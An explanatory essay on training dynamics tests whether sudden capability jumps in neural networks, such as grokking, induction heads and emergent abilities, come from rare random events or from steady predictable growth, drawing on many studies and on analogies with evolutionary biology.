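Grokking does not require chance events during training. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks on modular addition and division using all the training examples at every step, so the only randomness was in the setup, mainly the starting parameters. Of 356 completed runs with different settings, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. Random batches of data could not have triggered these jumps, although a deterministic process can still be hard to predict if tiny differences grow quickly.

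### Attention that forms while the loss is flat

In grokking, the network has a fixed set of examples to memorize. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, avoided this by generating 256 new examples at every step. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to read 16 numbers and write out the first number followed by the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. The network's attention has to pick out the right one or two inputs for each output.

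The network quickly learned the easy part, copying the first number, and then its loss plateaued. By around step 50, about 80 percent of its outputs were the same as the next output, and its internal representations of different positions had become almost parallel. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the correct inputs rose noticeably and the repetition declined. Over the whole run, the attention share climbed from near zero to about 0.8, much more gradually than the accuracy.

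Gopalani and Hu then tested whether attention was holding the network back. When they multiplied attention on the correct inputs by a constant greater than 1, the plateau ended sooner, including when they started at step 25, 50 or 75. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. They also gave a new network the finished attention weights and embeddings (its internal codes for the numbers) from an earlier run, and the remaining layers learned without a significant plateau. When they supplied the finished embeddings or later layers without the attention weights, the plateau remained. So the gradual growth of attention helped determine when the jump came.

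Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain why this growth is slow at first. In their simplest model, the network receives T inputs, each a list of d numbers, and only the last input matters. Attention starts evenly spread, so the last input receives a share of 1/T. The network must learn both to attend to that input and how to use it. A weight w measures progress on the second part. It grows slowly while attention is spread out, and attention cannot start to improve until w has grown. After that, growth in w and improvement in attention speed each other up.

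While the relevant input's share α is still small, their equations reduce to

dw/dt ≈ α/√d and dα/dt ≈ α²w/√d.

Solving these gives α ≈ e^(w²/2)/T and a plateau of about 1.25·T·√d time units. For T = 512 and d = 64, that is about 5,100 units, close to the 5,600 given by the formula that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations. The table shows how the hidden quantities change during this plateau.

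| Share of the plateau elapsed | w, relative to its final value | Attention on the relevant input, relative to the start | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 8 percent | 1.25 times | 0.04 percent |
| 90 percent | 21 percent | 3.9 times | 0.3 percent |
| 97 percent | 27 percent | 10 times | 1 percent |

The jump grows from something already present, but how much warning there is depends on what is measured. Attention has risen by a quarter at the halfway point, while w grows steadily from the first step. The model has no random element, since it always starts with uniform attention and w at zero, so every run would jump at the same time.

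Repetition in the data shortens the plateau. If the relevant input appears B times in a sequence, it receives B times as much attention at the start, and the plateau is about 1/B as long. Reusing one example across many sequences also shortens the plateau, because the network learns what to do with that example first, which improves its attention for all the others. With d = 64, using the same example in a quarter of the sequences would roughly halve the plateau.

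Zucchet and colleagues found similar effects in ordinary small transformers that had to look up one item in a list of pairs. Repetition within a sequence sped up learning by up to a factor of four, and repetition across sequences by a factor of two, but too much repetition led the networks to strategies that failed on normal data. Without repetition, the plateau's length grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made the plateau nearly five times as long. Such regular averages do not by themselves count against SSWM, because the average wait under SSWM also follows a simple formula, so the spread of individual waits is a better test.

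### A plateau that ends with a steady push

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reduced a similar jump to two parameters. Their transformer reads a sequence of symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before, with probabilities that differ between sequences. The network first learns to predict each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. After a long plateau, it abruptly starts to predict the next symbol from what followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

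The second strategy needs a two-part circuit called an induction head. One attention layer attaches to each symbol a record of the symbol before it, with strength δ. A second layer searches these records for the current symbol, with strength β. Neither part is much use alone, so in a simple calculation the loss near the start depends only on the product βδ. The starting point is therefore a saddle, from which β and δ could both become positive, which builds the circuit, or both become negative, which does not.

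A more careful calculation finds a slight slope at this point. Symbols are a little more likely than average to return after two steps, which pushes δ up, and a similar weak correlation pushes β up. For sequences of length N, the growth rates during the plateau are

dβ/dt ≈ I·H/(3N) and dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N),

where I and F are positive constants that describe the data and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Both strengths therefore grow in proportion to time until they are large enough for the loss to drop sharply. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the transition is "not governed by a rare fluctuation".

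The drop in loss is easier to anticipate when β grows at a constant rate than when a feature grows exponentially, as it does near an ordinary saddle. Halfway through the plateau, β is about halfway to the value at which the loss drops, while an exponentially growing feature that starts at 0.001 has reached only about 3 percent of its final size.

The team tested the explanation by altering the second-to-last symbol in each sequence, which removes the direct push on δ but leaves the push on β. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of time, because only the growth of β was driving it. The theory also predicts that the plateau lengthens in proportion to N/ln N, so increasing N from 1,024 to 2,048 symbols should make it about 1.8 times as long. This prediction held in the reduced model and in a simplified transformer, but the theory does not cover the more sophisticated training methods and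 position encodings that practical models use.

Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is another way to check whether a plateau ends through a chance crossing of a ridge or a steady drift. Like the batch size, the learning rate affects how noisy training is, so even a modest change could greatly alter the wait for a chance crossing. A steady drift takes half as long when the steps are twice as large. In *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment*, Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai (2026) found the pattern expected of steady drift over a tenfold range of learning rates. Their networks classified images of handwritten digits and stayed near chance accuracy for hundreds of steps, although they largely retained information about the digits internally. The experiment used an alternative to gradient descent that sends errors back through fixed random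 connections, so the result may not apply to ordinary training.

### How much jump times vary between seeds

A single memoryless wait has a coefficient of variation of 1, while the simplest saddle model predicts about 0.08 to 0.15. Several grokking studies can be compared with these values.

Kataria repeated ten settings with five seeds each and found a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.08 for grokking time. In one of the slowest settings, grokking took 11,060 steps on average with a standard deviation of 1,503, a coefficient of 0.14. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports an average of 3,398 steps and a standard deviation of 361 over nine runs with the same weight decay, a coefficient of 0.11. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) put the random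 variation between runs with identical settings at roughly 20 percent.

These samples are small, but a memoryless process would very rarely produce such regular times. Five independent memoryless waits have a coefficient of variation of 0.08 or less about once in 18,000 attempts, and nine have one of 0.11 or less about once in ten million. The results therefore rule out a memoryless wait that takes up most of the plateau, but they are consistent with a short random wait after a long predictable phase. For example, the coefficient would also be 0.08 if grokking took 9,200 fixed steps followed by a memoryless wait averaging 800 steps.

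One of Kataria's settings is an exception. The paper's table lists its coefficient as 0.68, although the text gives 18 percent as the maximum. Grokking in this setting took only about 350 steps on average, and one of the five runs never grokked. Runs that don't jump in the time allowed are a general problem for this test, because leaving them out makes jump times look more regular than they are.

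Mixing runs from different settings makes the jump times look more random. Kataria also fitted a standard waiting-time distribution to all 356 runs together, adjusting for the settings, and obtained a shape parameter of 1.4, which corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about 0.72. A shape parameter of 1 would mean the jumps were memoryless. The formula for the effect of the settings is only approximate, so its errors add to the apparent randomness. A forecaster with one run per setting could easily conclude that the jumps were almost memoryless, even though repeated runs of the same setting agree closely.

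### When some runs succeed and others fail

Jump times are not always regular. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two separate groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. Every one-layer model failed. Some runs succeeded once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and the share of successes then rose gradually with size.

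This affects whether progress looks sudden when researchers compare models of increasing size, because they usually train only one model per size. If one model falls in the low group and the next, slightly larger model falls in the high group, the curve shows a jump even though the chance of success has barely changed. Zhao and colleagues found some seeds for which accuracy rose almost in a straight line with model size and others for which it jumped.

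The two groups remained when the team measured the largest error on any digit with a continuous loss, so they were not an artifact of pass-or-fail scoring. A similar split appeared in a language model with half a billion parameters. The team randomized part of the model's final layers 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When 5 percent of the data were exam questions, most runs scored near zero because they never learned the answer format. At 10 percent the runs split into two groups, and above 20 percent all 80 runs learned the format.

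Zhao and colleagues measured final performance, so their results do not show when each run jumped or whether the failed runs would have succeeded later. Several processes could leave half the runs on each side of a jump when training stops, but they would lead to different results if training continued.

| Process | Success after 1.25 times the original training | After 2 times | After 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
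| Memoryless wait | 58 percent | 75 percent | 94 percent |
| Ordinary saddle, starting size 0.001 | 91 percent | over 99.9 percent | nearly 100 percent |
| Flatter saddle, one unit | 59 percent | 74 percent | 87 percent |
| Failed runs permanently stuck | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |

Extending the failed runs would therefore distinguish between most of these explanations, but a flatter saddle and a memoryless wait would be hard to tell apart without very long runs.

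The experiments of Gibson and colleagues show how runs can get stuck. Their network could lower its loss either by forming the induction head or by memorizing the sets of probabilities used in training. It memorized the sets when there were few and formed the induction head when there were many. At the boundary, around 94 sets, they trained 64 seeds. Each run either formed the induction head early or had not formed it after 50,000 steps. If the wait were memoryless, the successes would have been scattered throughout the run.

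Gibson and colleagues attribute the split to competition between the two strategies. Whichever first predicts better gets more influence over the output, which weakens the training signal for the other. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the boundary, and making memorization easier by telling the network which set of probabilities was in use raised it tenfold. Because one improvement can prevent another, this is much closer to clonal interference than what happens in simple networks whose features all add up. Small random differences then matter a great deal near the boundary and very little far from it.

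Grokking can be similarly fragile. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that training is generally sensitive to tiny numerical differences, and that individual seeds flip between grokking and not grokking as a result. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained 1,000 networks to decide whether two numbers had the same parity. Only 177 reached 95 percent test accuracy within 10,000 steps. If the wait were memoryless, it would average about 51,000 steps, and about 18 percent of the remaining networks would succeed in each further 10,000. If the networks were leaving an ordinary saddle, about 95 percent would have succeeded by step 14,600. The published success count alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

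### Restarting runs from inside a plateau

A more direct test would be to save a network partway through its plateau and continue training it many times with different random choices. Suppose the jump comes at step 10,000 on average. If the wait is memoryless, copies that branch off at step 8,000 should need another 10,000 steps on average, the same as copies that branch off at the start. If a feature is growing out of a saddle, they should need only about 2,000 more. The citrate replays in Lenski's experiment used the same idea. Ten copies from each of a few checkpoints would be enough to detect the difference, because the average of ten memoryless waits is usually within about a third of the true mean.

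The copies must receive new random choices. Otherwise they would repeat the original run, including any lucky event that ended its plateau. The training method must also keep using randomness, for example by drawing a new batch of data at every step. With full-batch training, the experimenter would have to add small random disturbances.

In a related experiment, Lin and Wang saved checkpoints at many points during the plateau in each of 70 runs on three grokking tasks, then started 239,260 branches from them. Each branch had slightly more or less weight decay for 500 steps and then returned to normal. Because they changed the weight decay and kept the random state the same, they measured how a disturbance shifts the jump, which is not quite the memoryless test.

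The effect of the disturbance depended strongly on its timing. In one run, the network had memorized its examples by step 375 and reached 95 percent test accuracy at about step 9,600. Disturbances before about step 5,000 made the jump earlier or later with no consistent pattern. After about step 5,500, increasing weight decay reliably made the jump earlier and decreasing it made the jump later, and larger changes had larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern appeared.

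This is evidence against a memoryless wait, under which the network would respond to disturbances in the same way throughout the plateau. It also suggests that training can become more predictable during the plateau. Early on, changing the weight decay by 1 to 5 percent could redirect training toward a quite different solution, and in some runs many branches did not reach 95 percent accuracy by step 40,000. Later disturbances mostly changed how quickly the network reached much the same solution.

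Lin and Wang selected runs with long plateaus and sharp jumps for two of the tasks. On the odd-or-even task, only 105 of the 1,000 networks met their criteria. On the third task, modular addition, they used 16 seeds without selection and found a consistent pattern.

Truong and colleagues intervened more drastically, either removing weight decay or freezing the overall size of the parameters right after memorization. None of the six altered runs grokked, while all three unaltered ones did. The plateau therefore ended only if the parameters could keep slowly shrinking.

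### Measures chosen in hindsight

A weakness of most of these hidden measures, which Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers can typically construct them only after the ability has appeared. Nanda's team had to know which waves the trained network used, and Gopalani and Hu had to know which inputs the network should attend to. A network also has thousands of quantities one could plot, and some will by coincidence rise before any jump.

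Choosing which quantity to study after seeing the jump is a smaller problem for explaining a jump than for forecasting one. If changing a quantity during the plateau changes when the jump comes, as with attention in Gopalani and Hu's experiments, coincidence is not a plausible explanation for the link between them, however the researchers chose the quantity. A forecast needs a measure and a threshold fixed in advance.

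Truong and colleagues come closest to meeting that standard. They track V, the sum of the squared parameters, which requires no knowledge of the rule the network will learn. After memorization V shrinks roughly exponentially, and grokking comes when it reaches a threshold V*. The predicted delay is

(1/(2κηλ))·ln(V₀/V*),

where V₀ is the value at memorization, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and κ is a constant of about 0.24 for their main network. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, V halves about every 1,400 steps. They estimated κ and V* from one setting and predicted the delays of 26 runs with other settings, which varied 41-fold. The average error was 17.7 percent, about as small as the random variation between identical runs allows. The threshold still had to come from runs that had already grokked, and angular movement of the parameters also has to be large enough for grokking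 to occur.

The same measure can fail on another task. In Lin and Wang's odd-or-even task, the overall size of the parameters stayed within about 4 percent of its starting value throughout the plateau. The plateau lasted thousands of steps, but restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 steps before the ordinary test loss did. The growth of the correct feature inside the network gave no earlier sign. The consistent response to weight decay appeared about 4,000 steps before the jump, but measuring it requires waiting for the branches to jump, so it could not have served as a warning.

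False alarms are also possible. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes that grokking occurs after a measure called spectral entropy falls below a threshold. Its formula explains about 54 percent of the variation in timing. But in a network without attention, the entropy fell well below the threshold and grokking did not follow.

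## Language-model pretraining runs: many overlapping jumps under a smooth loss

Language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The loss usually falls smoothly during a pretraining run. This can happen even if individual skills improve in jumps, because the loss is an average over a vast number of different predictions, and a jump in one skill may affect only a few of them.

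### The one visible bump

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described the clearest exception in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Early in pretraining, models with more than one layer suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The team measured this ability by the gap between the loss on the 50th token of a passage and the loss on the 500th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, which is 1 or 2 percent of the way through a large model's training. The change left a small bump in the loss curve, the only place where the loss started falling faster instead of slowing down.

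Induction heads, the two-part circuits that Gibson and colleagues studied in their small transformer, formed during the same period. If a passage contains "The Dursleys" and later "The Durs", an induction head attends to what followed the earlier "Durs" and makes "leys" more likely to come next.

The circuit's two parts sit in different layers, so one-layer models cannot form it, and they never showed the jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that a single head could also use the previous token, one-layer models improved too, and deeper ones jumped earlier. Removing the induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced their use of earlier text. For the largest models, the team had only correlational evidence, from about 15 snapshots per run.

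Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the number of updates before induction heads start to form:

U ≈ 574,000/(B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of passages in each update and C is their length in tokens. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for 16 passages per update and about 1,300 for 128.

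The effect of batch size is useful for the arrival test. If the heads had to wait for a rare lucky example, eight times as many passages per update would bring that example eight times sooner. The formula gives only a 2.2-fold speed-up, and Aoyama and colleagues saw little change beyond 128 passages. This suggests that the heads grow under the average gradient. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of that average, which helps until the estimate is good enough.

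The timing test also counts against a rare event. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three seeds each, and the heads formed at nearly the same point across seeds. If each run had been waiting for a rare event that was equally likely at every step, the longest of three waits would typically be about six times the shortest.

Predicting the jump still requires knowing the data. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed that in a minimal task, the wait before induction heads form grows with the square of the passage length, so doubling the length quadruples the wait. In ordinary text, however, doubling the length shortens the wait by about 35 percent. Aoyama and colleagues explain that longer passages are harder to search but also contain more tokens and more repeated word pairs. When repetitions were too rare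 or too unreliable, the heads did not form.

### Two jumps inside one drop

A masked language model learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained one such model, BERT, with three random seeds. In each run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Scores on a test of English grammar jumped somewhat later, during the same drop.

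The team then added a penalty that discouraged attention between related words. Models trained with it never developed the attention pattern, and their grammar scores never jumped. The second jump therefore depended on the first, and the apparently single drop in the loss contained at least two improvements.

### How far events move between seeds

The best evidence on repeated runs comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extended Pythia, an open family of language models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes. The seeds changed the starting parameters and the composition of the batches. On tasks the models could do at all, accuracy began to improve after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, regardless of size or seed.

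The researchers also fitted a statistical model that divided each run into five stages based on properties of the parameters, such as their overall size. The table gives the average step at which each new stage began, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Parameters | Second stage | Third stage | Fourth stage | Fifth stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
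| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million, without two outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

When memoryless waits follow one another, their delays add up. Four such waits of the lengths in the first row would give the fifth stage a standard deviation of about 60,000 steps, more than 20 times the actual value. The 410-million-parameter runs varied far more at first, for reasons van der Wal and colleagues leave open, but they were close together again by the fifth stage. However, these stages describe parameters, not skills, and all the runs used the same learning-rate schedule, which may have helped align them.

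In two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, the loss spiked and accuracy fell sharply. The clearest rare events in this collection were therefore failures rather than gains in ability. The parameters of both runs had departed from the usual sequence of stages long before accuracy fell. Still, predicting a run's final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 steps of data, which was too late to save much computing.

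In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured skills directly by testing public snapshots of models on 91 simple tasks. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Copying came first, followed by changes of letter case, word endings, translation and finally harder tasks that combine several operations. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs, although many of the models had learned from different data.

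If the waits were memoryless, the order in which skills are learned would often vary unless their average waits were very different. A skill that takes twice as long as another on average would still come first a third of the time. But the agreement in order depends on how learning is defined, and it weakened considerably when Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score. Their snapshots were also about 20 billion tokens apart, so they are better evidence of the order of the gains than of how sudden each one was.

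### Why the total loss is smooth

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way that a smooth curve could be the sum of many jumps. In their model, prediction requires many separate skills, or "quanta", each of which a network either has or lacks. The k-th most common skill matters for a share p_k of predictions, proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. The network learns the most common skills first.

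In the simplest version, each prediction needs only one skill, and lacking it always adds the same amount to the loss. After the network has learned n skills, the loss that further learning could remove is proportional to the sum of p_k over the remaining skills, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). This part of the loss therefore follows a power law, like the scaling laws that relate a language model's loss to its size and training data.

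The next table shows the case α = 1. It assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill is useful, as Michaud and colleagues suggest for training on fresh data.

| Skills learned | Training time (first skill = 1) | Removable loss still left | Share of that removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39 percent | 39 percent |
| 10 | 100 | 5.8 percent | 8.7 percent |
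| 100 | 10,000 | 0.6 percent | 1 percent |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.06 percent | 0.1 percent |

The first few skills produce obvious steps in the loss curve, but by the hundredth the steps are too small to see. After n skills, the next one removes a fraction of about α/n of the remaining removable loss. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for the Pythia models by comparing models of different sizes. With that value, the skill after the hundredth removes less than a tenth of a percent of what remains, and halving the removable loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

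The steps also overlap, because each skill takes time to learn. In the two-weight network that Saxe and colleagues' equations describe, rising from 10 to 90 percent of full strength took about a third as long as reaching half strength from the start. If the skills in the table behaved the same way, about 16 would be partway through their rise when the hundredth reached half strength, and about 160 when the thousandth did. Such a run would fail the order test completely, even though every skill has its own plateau and jump.

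### Tests of the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first checked the idea on an artificial problem with 500 sparse-parity tasks that appeared at different frequencies. The loss on each task had its own plateau and drop, while the average loss fell smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 64 tasks, in which the transition in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as that of a typical single task. The network generally learned the more common tasks earlier.

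The largest test on real text is *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 110 pretraining runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one run, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. An S-shaped curve fitted most of each token's improvement. The drops in loss had similar shapes but came at widely different times, many early in training and progressively fewer later. This spread of times was enough to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell.

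In the examples Wang and colleagues show from three independent runs, the loss on a given token also dropped at about the same point each time. In another experiment, they used a first run to find samples containing many tokens that the model would learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then repeated that stretch of training with more of those samples, and the loss on separate test text fell 11 percent faster. A schedule based on one run would be of little use if the timing of learning depended on rare random events.

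Fitting one S-shaped curve to each token's loss cannot show whether the loss fell in several smaller steps. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, and called these tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separated such combined improvements by splitting each change in the loss among directions in parameter space. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, ordinary loss curves distinguished only the digit positions, but splitting the loss by direction also showed when the model learned to carry.

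But smooth power-law loss is weak evidence for the model's other assumptions. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs and found power-law scaling even when the data contained no power-law structure. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a smooth curve that thousands of skills remain to be learned one after another, or how common the next one is.

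The model also usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with training steps, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). The paper proposes an alternative "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills in sequence instead of in parallel at different speeds. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to training time, and the loss falls as fast with steps as it does with parameters. The Domino model would pass the order test but still differ from SSWM, because each skill starts when the previous one is finished, with no random wait.

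### Gradient steps and recombination

Overlapping improvements have very different consequences in an asexual population. Suppose two beneficial mutations, with advantages of 5 and 4 percent, are each carried by a different 1 percent of the cells. The weaker one rises to about 20 percent of the population by generation 119, then declines as the stronger one takes over, so the population loses a beneficial mutation it already had. This is called clonal interference.

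Recombination during sexual reproduction can keep the weaker mutation from being lost by bringing both mutations into the same descendants. If it mixed the two genes freely in every generation, each mutation would spread at close to its own pace. The stronger would reach half the population after about 92 generations and the weaker after about 115, and both would reach fixation.

Gradient descent is closer to the second case. The gradient of the total loss averages the gradients from all the examples in a batch, so a single step combines the changes useful for arithmetic, grammar and anything else in that batch. Because one network receives them all, each improvement can survive even when many arise at once. Ordinary pretraining therefore has no counterpart to SSWM's requirement that successful mutations come one at a time.

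The comparison with recombination has limits. Recombination shuffles variants that already exist in different individuals, whereas gradient descent calculates a new change to one set of parameters. Those parameters are also shared between skills, much as one gene can affect several traits. To first order, a step that follows the gradient g_A of one skill changes the loss on another by

−η·(g_A · g_B),

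where η is the learning rate and the dot product measures how far the two gradients agree. A positive product means that practice on A also improves B, while a negative one means that it makes B worse. In a network with a million parameters, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.001, so unrelated skills could improve together with little conflict. Skills that use the same circuits can conflict much more.

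Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". When induction heads formed, they raised the probability the model gave to a third "Dursley", so its prediction of "Potter" got worse during the same jump that improved its predictions of most repeated phrases.

Chen and colleagues found competition between whole strategies. When they suppressed the grammatical attention pattern, the model improved through an alternative strategy at about step 6,000, earlier than the usual drop. Suppressing the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps led to a better model later, although the advantage faded with longer training. Suppressing it past the start of the alternative strategy damaged performance and kept the grammatical pattern from forming for a long time. Here an early improvement can block a later one, as in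 clonal interference, even though both strategies belong to a single network.

Smaller models can also get worse at skills they had learned. In the PolyPythias runs, accuracy on some tasks fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this to a known problem in which a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for the range of words it must predict.

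### Skills that need other skills

Liu and colleagues criticize the simplest quantization model for treating skills as independent. Their tasks included 38 composites that chain simpler operations, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite appeared no earlier than either of its components. If the three appeared in random order, the composite would come last only about a third of the time. But the dependence isn't strict, because the composite appeared before one component in 19 comparisons and before both in three. A model may have a shortcut to the composite, or the test of a component may be harder than the component itself.

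Liu and colleagues also reconstructed a composite task's learning curve without testing the model on that task. They used the curves of other tasks for which the model had similar internal representations. The reconstructions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation on average, depending on the model. The method needs the other tasks' scores from the same point in training, so it can replace a test but doesn't forecast a jump.

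The training data help determine which skills depend on which. In one experiment by Minniti and colleagues, each "child" task combined the answer to a "parent" task with an extra calculation. When child examples were only 1.1 times as common as parent examples, networks learned the parent tasks first. When child examples were five times as common, networks learned most of the child tasks before the parent tasks, apparently by a direct route. A list of prerequisites correct for one training set could therefore be wrong for another.

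Okawa and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied dependence in models that generate images. They explain the sudden arrival of composite abilities with a simple calculation. Suppose a composite needs n basic abilities, and the network acquires each of them with probability p at every step. The probability that it has all of them by step t is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

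The table applies this formula to p = 0.001.

| Basic abilities needed | 10 percent chance by step | 50 percent chance by step | 90 percent chance by step | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 693 | 2,300 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,580 | 2,700 | 4,560 | 0.43 |

The basic abilities in this calculation arrive after memoryless waits, as SSWM predicts, but the wait for the composite ability is not memoryless. The composite is very unlikely at first, then becomes likely over a comparatively short period. A forecaster who knew that nine of the ten basic abilities were in place could estimate when the composite would arrive much better than one who looked only at the composite. The formula gives the probability that a network has the composite ability, so it predicts a smooth rise across many runs and a single jump within each.

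Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, propose that a jump can occur without a single final ingredient. They trained transformers on an artificial language with rules about which properties can describe which entities. The models saw only some of the valid pairs and had to infer the rest. The researchers compare this to percolation, in which a large connected cluster suddenly forms in a network as links accumulate.

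A model's knowledge of 900 entities and 400 properties can be drawn as a network, with a point for each entity and property and a link for every pair the model has learned. If each possible link is present with probability q, an entity leads to about 400q properties, and each of those leads to about 900q other entities. Chains of links die out while the product of these two numbers is below 1 and spread through much of the network once it is above 1. The product reaches 1 at q = 1/600, when the model has learned about 600 of the 360,000 possible links. In general, the number of links at the threshold is the square root of the product of the number of entities and the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues expect the point of emergence to scale in the same way.

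Near the threshold, a few more links can connect many small clusters, and the model can suddenly generalize to pairs absent from its training data. The order in which links form is random, but in a large network this hardly affects how many are needed. The jump is therefore both abrupt and predictable, provided that someone can count the links. Nobody has a ready-made list of the relevant entities and properties for real language models, and Lubana and colleagues leave that application to future work.

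Skills can also build on one another. Neural networks that generate data from an artificial grammar would need to learn the lower-level rules before the higher ones, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports this order for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Their output follows local rules first and becomes consistent over longer distances as training continues. In experiments on web text and photographs, output also became consistent over longer distances during training.

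### Why dependence makes jumps cluster

When several skills share a missing prerequisite, they can all become learnable at once. Olsson and colleagues suggest this possibility for induction heads: the key change may have been that the model learned to pass information between layers, which would have made induction heads and other circuits possible. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that several other kinds of attention head appear in Pythia models between about 2 and 10 billion tokens of training, close to when induction heads appear.

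The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of basic abilities. When a network with 19 abilities learns a 20th, it adds 19 possible pairs and 171 possible triples. Most of these combinations may be useless, and some will need further training, but a network that learns basic abilities at a steady rate can still develop a growing number of composite ones.

Clustering makes forecasts of the number of new skills much less certain. Suppose 100 skills appear in an average month of training. If they arrived independently at random, the standard deviation would be 10, and a month with 200 would practically never happen. If they arrived in random bundles of 20, the average would still be 100, but the standard deviation would be about 45, and about one month in 30 would have 200 or more. Gillespie's inference that proteins change in bursts rests on the same reasoning. In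 real training runs, jumps recur at similar times across seeds, so the runs appear more regular than this example, and a forecaster may be able to learn the timing of a cluster from an earlier run with the same data and settings.

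## Successive frontier models: loss, capability thresholds and scoring effects

A training curve follows one network through one run. Plots of AI progress more often show a series of finished models, each from its own run, against size, release date or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Such a series can jump even if no skill jumped during any of the runs. The next model might be ten times larger, its developer might have changed the data, or one run might have turned out better than another by chance, as happened with different seeds in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. A skill can also jump during every run without producing a jump in the series, if all the finished models have it.

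### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

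One of their examples shows that people can misjudge a plateau. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing without the changes they had proposed, but only in its largest version, with 540 billion parameters. The next smaller PaLM had used about a tenth of the compute, so even a gradual rise between the two would have looked like a jump.

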